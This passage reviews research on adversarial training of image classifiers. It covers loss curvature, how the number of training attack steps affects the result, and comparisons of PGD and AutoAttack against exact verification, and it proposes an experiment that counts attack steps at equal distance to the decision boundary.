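The curvature of the loss around an image provides more direct evidence. Curvature measures how quickly the gradient changes as the input moves, and a linear loss has none. If adversarial training mainly made the search harder, curvature should rise.

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, found that it falls sharply. They took a ResNet-18 with ordinary training on CIFAR-10 and trained it for 20 more epochs on adversarial examples. Before and after, they measured the curvature at 100 test images in 3,072 directions, as many as the image has values. They also attacked both versions with ε = 4/255:

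| Network | FGSM, one step | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before adversarial training | 38.0% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| After adversarial training | 61.0% | 57.2% | 56.9% |

A one-step attack overestimated the first network's robustness by at least 37.8 points, because the gradient at the original image was a poor guide to the rest of the box. After adversarial training, the gap between one-step and 20-step attacks was only 4.1 points. The network was harder to fool, but a short attack gave a much better estimate of what a longer one could do. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues call this somewhat paradoxical.

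They explain it with a two-class model in which the loss near the image is roughly quadratic. Let $c$ be the amount by which the loss must rise before the answer changes, $g$ the length of the gradient and $\nu$ the largest curvature in any direction. The Euclidean length of the smallest perturbation that fools the classifier is then at least

$$\frac{g}{\nu}\left(\sqrt{1+\frac{2\nu c}{g^2}}-1\right)$$

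With $c = g = 1$, this minimum is 0.5 when the curvature is 4, and it approaches 1 as the curvature approaches zero. A loss that curves upwards rises faster than a linear estimate from its gradient, so it reaches the critical level sooner. Reducing the curvature can therefore both move the boundary farther away and make that estimate more accurate.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues penalised curvature directly to test whether low curvature causes the robustness or only accompanies it. Their training method, CURE, penalises the difference between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a nearby point in the FGSM direction. It doesn't train the network to classify adversarial examples correctly. Under 20-step PGD with ε = 8/255, a wide residual network had 0.0% accuracy after ordinary training, 41.4% with CURE and 45.8% with adversarial training. With 100 steps, accuracy with CURE fell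 only to 41.1%.

Croce and Hein later attacked what appears to be the same CURE network with AutoAttack, and its accuracy fell to 38.50%. The earlier test therefore overstated the network's robustness by about 3 points, but most of the measured robustness remained. Lower curvature accounts for much of the effect of adversarial training, though perhaps not all of it.

### How weak training attacks hide adversarial examples

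Qin and colleagues showed that the effect of adversarial training depends on the attack it uses. They trained the same type of network on CIFAR-10 with 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 PGD steps. For each network, they searched the box for the largest difference between the actual loss and the loss that the gradient at the original image would predict. They then attacked each network with targeted runs at ε = 8/255:

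| Attack steps in training | Largest departure from linearity | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | around 10 | 84.42% | 0.0% |
| 2 | around 10 | 83.67% | 0.0% |
| 4 | around 0.1 | 87.70% | 45.91% |
| 8 | around 0.1 | 87.20% | 46.03% |
| 16 | around 0.1 | 86.78% | 46.14% |

The errors in the predicted loss differ by orders of magnitude. An error of 10 is far larger than the range from 0.69 to 2.30, within which the loss alone does not determine whether a ten-class classifier is correct, while an error of 0.1 rarely matters.

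Training with one or two steps produced a curved loss and left adversarial examples around every test image, while four or more steps produced a nearly linear loss and real resistance to a strong attack. Increasing the training steps from four to 16 added only 0.23 points. The early plateau that Mądry and colleagues found fits this pattern, since they trained their CIFAR-10 network with seven steps.

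A short search during training can also work, depending on what the training penalises. Qin and colleagues trained a network to keep its loss close to linear, using two steps to search for the largest departure from linearity. Under their strongest attack, this network kept 44.50% accuracy, while one trained with two-step adversarial training had 0%.

They suspect that even full-strength adversarial training hides some adversarial examples. Stronger attacks lowered the accuracy of one adversarially trained network from 54.43% to 48.79%, and that of a network trained with their linearity penalty from 53.32% to 51.14%. But most of the first network's decline came from switching to targeted attacks. Its gradients seem to have led untargeted attacks towards the wrong class, and extra steps would not have corrected that.

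Durgule's measurements fit this pattern less well. They compare the directions of successive gradients using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for those at right angles. At the first step, the average similarity was 0.76 for the network trained at ε = 0.1 and only 0.20 for the one trained at 0.2, although the second network was far more robust at the larger ε. A robust network's gradient can therefore turn by nearly a right angle in one step.

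This need not contradict Qin and colleagues, because the two studies measured different things. If the loss is almost flat near the image, the gradient is tiny and can easily change direction while the loss stays close to linear. Durgule also suggests that the second network has a flatter loss near the start of the attack. PGD would still be affected, because its steps don't shrink with the gradient.

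### Training with larger limits

Liu, Salzmann and colleagues (2020), in *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training*, found that a larger ε makes the training loss sharper and harder to minimise. This result is about the loss as a function of the network's weights, which the developer adjusts, not the pixels, which the attacker adjusts. A small change in the weights can make the worst adversarial example for an image jump to another part of the box, which abruptly changes the gradient used for training. Even then, the loss can still be smooth as a function of the pixels.

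The attacks in the same paper are more relevant. The table gives average accuracy for networks that Liu, Salzmann and colleagues trained with a constant ε:

| Attack | MNIST, ε = 0.4 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| PGD as used in training (50 steps on MNIST, 10 on CIFAR-10) | 91.42% | 45.00% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 89.14% | 45.03% |
| Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, 100 steps | 84.82% | 42.74% |
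| Square Attack | 80.42% | 49.41% |

On CIFAR-10, ten times as many steps made no difference, and the gradient-free Square Attack did worse than PGD. On MNIST, Square Attack lowered accuracy 11 points further than the PGD attack used in training. The MNIST networks therefore had many adversarial examples that following the gradient did not find, even though the training attack took 50 steps.

A large ε may make this more likely, but the two columns also differ in dataset and architecture. Zero gradients like those in Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network could also explain the result, regardless of the limit.

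### Comparing attacks with exact results

Exact verification can show whether the surviving images are safe, and it is practical for small networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs). A ReLU outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. Once each unit is fixed as on or off, the network is linear and easy to analyse. But the number of on-off combinations to check doubles with each undecided unit.

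*Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) reduced the search by first proving that most units can't switch anywhere in the box. In one adversarially trained MNIST network with 400 units, this left an average of only 55 unresolved per image. The verifier then either found an adversarial example or proved that none existed for each of the 10,000 test images, in about ten hours on eight processors.

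The next table compares PGD with the exact result for this network and for four others on which the verifier resolved every image. Each of those four was trained for a different perturbation limit with certified training, which lowers a provable upper bound on the loss instead of the loss that an attack finds. In the last column, an image counts as breakable if the network classifies the clean version correctly but an adversarial example exists.

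| Training | ε | Accuracy under PGD | Exact robust accuracy | Breakable images that PGD missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 0.1 | 90.97% | 90.26% | 71 of 572 (12%) |
| Certified | 0.1 | 95.89% | 95.62% | 27 of 249 (11%) |
| Certified | 0.2 | 90.46% | 89.32% | 114 of 645 (18%) |
| Certified | 0.3 | 77.30% | 74.21% | 309 of 1,439 (21%) |
| Certified | 0.4 | 60.78% | 51.02% | 976 of 2,285 (43%) |

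On the adversarially trained network, 9,097 images survived PGD, and 9,026 of them (99.2%) were truly safe, meaning that no adversarial example existed within the limit. PGD missed about one in eight of the images that it could have broken, but this hardly affects robust accuracy here because most images were safe.

On the certified networks at ε = 0.4, PGD missed more than four in ten breakable images and overestimated robust accuracy by almost 10 points. Tjeng and colleagues also found that PGD was far more likely to miss an image whose nearest adversarial example was almost ε away. In the linear example, an attack on such an image succeeds only when nearly every pixel has reached the correct edge, so a few wrong signs are enough to make it fail.

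For a second adversarially trained network, which had convolutional layers, the verifier reached its limit of 20 minutes per image on some images without a result. The network's accuracy under PGD was 95.90%, and its true adversarial accuracy is between 92.79% and 95.79%. PGD may therefore have missed adversarial examples for as many as 311 images, although the verifier found them for only 11.

AutoAttack came closer to the exact robust accuracy in a test with a larger perturbation limit. Croce and Hein ran it with ε = 0.3 on an MNIST network that Zhang and colleagues published in 2020. The network kept 93.96% accuracy under the attack, and Zhang and colleagues had proved that its true robust accuracy was at least 93.32%. AutoAttack therefore missed adversarial examples for at most 64 of the 9,396 images that the network still classified correctly.

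Auto-PGD with cross-entropy left accuracy at 95.32% on the same network, so it missed at least 136 breakable images. Square Attack left it at 93.97% and accounted for almost all of the ensemble's strength. Zhang and colleagues also used certified training, which makes a network easier to verify. The close agreement between attack and verification shows that images that survive a strong attack can be safe, but it doesn't show that they are safe on an ordinary adversarially trained network.

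### Distance before and after training

To separate the two effects, researchers need to know the true distance to the decision boundary before and after adversarial training. Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, measured this distance on a very small MNIST network with fewer than 100 hidden units. For each of ten digits, they used a verifier to find the smallest perturbation that would produce each of the nine wrong answers, then compared it with the perturbation found by Carlini and Wagner's smallest-perturbation attack.

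The verifier finished on both versions of the network in 35 of the 90 cases. The table gives the average largest change to any one pixel in those cases, with brightness scaled from 0 to 1:

| Network | Found by the attack | True minimum | Average reduction over the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.042 | 0.039 | 12% |
| Adversarial training | 0.180 | 0.165 | 11% |

Adversarial training increased the distance to the nearest adversarial example by a factor of 4.2, from about 10 brightness levels (0.039) to 42. The attack was as accurate after training as before, so the larger distance doesn't mean it had become worse at searching. If training had only made the examples harder to find, the attack's distance would have risen while the true minimum stayed at about 10 levels.

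In 7 of the 35 cases, however, the nearest adversarial example moved closer, by an average of 12.8%. Some images can therefore become easier to attack even when the average distance increases.

The attack also failed badly in a few cases. For one digit, a 9, the nearest adversarial example on the adversarially trained network was 21% to 47% closer than the one the attack had found, depending on the target. The gradient had initially led the attack away from the nearest example. A small first step in the right direction corrected this, but random first steps didn't help much, so a tester using ordinary restarts would probably have missed the same examples.

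Carlini, Katz and colleagues also counted how many ReLUs switched on or off between each digit and its adversarial example, and found no significant difference between the two networks. Since the adversarial examples were about four times farther from the digits after adversarial training, this suggests that fewer ReLUs switched per unit of distance. That would agree with the lower curvature measured on CIFAR-10.

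This is the best evidence that adversarial training moves the boundary, but it comes from a tiny network and ten digits. The 35 cases are also a selected group, because the verifier finished on 81 of 90 cases for the adversarially trained network and only 38 for the ordinary one. The experiment measured distances, so it doesn't show how many steps PGD would have needed at a fixed distance limit.

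### Counting steps at equal distance

A researcher could combine the two measurements by scaling each image's limit to its distance from the boundary. The verifier would first find the smallest ε at which each image has an adversarial example, both for an ordinary network and for an adversarially trained one. The researcher would then set ε to 1.5 times that distance and η to ε/4, and count the steps PGD takes from the original image.

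On a linear classifier, the attack would succeed on every image at the third step, however far away the boundary was. Any additional steps would be needed because the gradient changes direction. If the attack succeeded on both networks after about three steps, adversarial training would have moved the boundary without making the search harder. If the attack often needed 50 steps on the adversarially trained network, or failed after 1,000 steps although an adversarial example certainly existed, adversarial training would also have made the search harder.

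The researcher should repeat the count with ε at 1.1 times the distance, because PGD tends to miss examples close to the limit. A run with ε at 0.9 times the distance should never succeed, so it also checks the software.

The researcher would also run PGD at one fixed ε for all images, as in an ordinary test, and use the verifier to check every image that PGD failed to break. This would separate the images that have no adversarial example within ε from those that have one PGD missed. Only the second group would be evidence of a harder search.

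Seven yes-or-no checks can narrow a distance between 0 and 0.4 to within about 0.003. At the speed Tjeng and colleagues reported for their 400-unit network, this would take about seven hours for 1,000 images. Larger limits and ordinary networks would probably take longer, so the first experiments would have to use small networks. For larger networks, a strong attack can estimate the distance but can't prove that no closer example exists.

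The comparison should include a third network, adversarially trained with only one or two attack steps. Qin and colleagues' results suggest that this network's adversarial examples are close to the original inputs but hard to find, so if the test can detect a harder search, the step counts should be high for this network.
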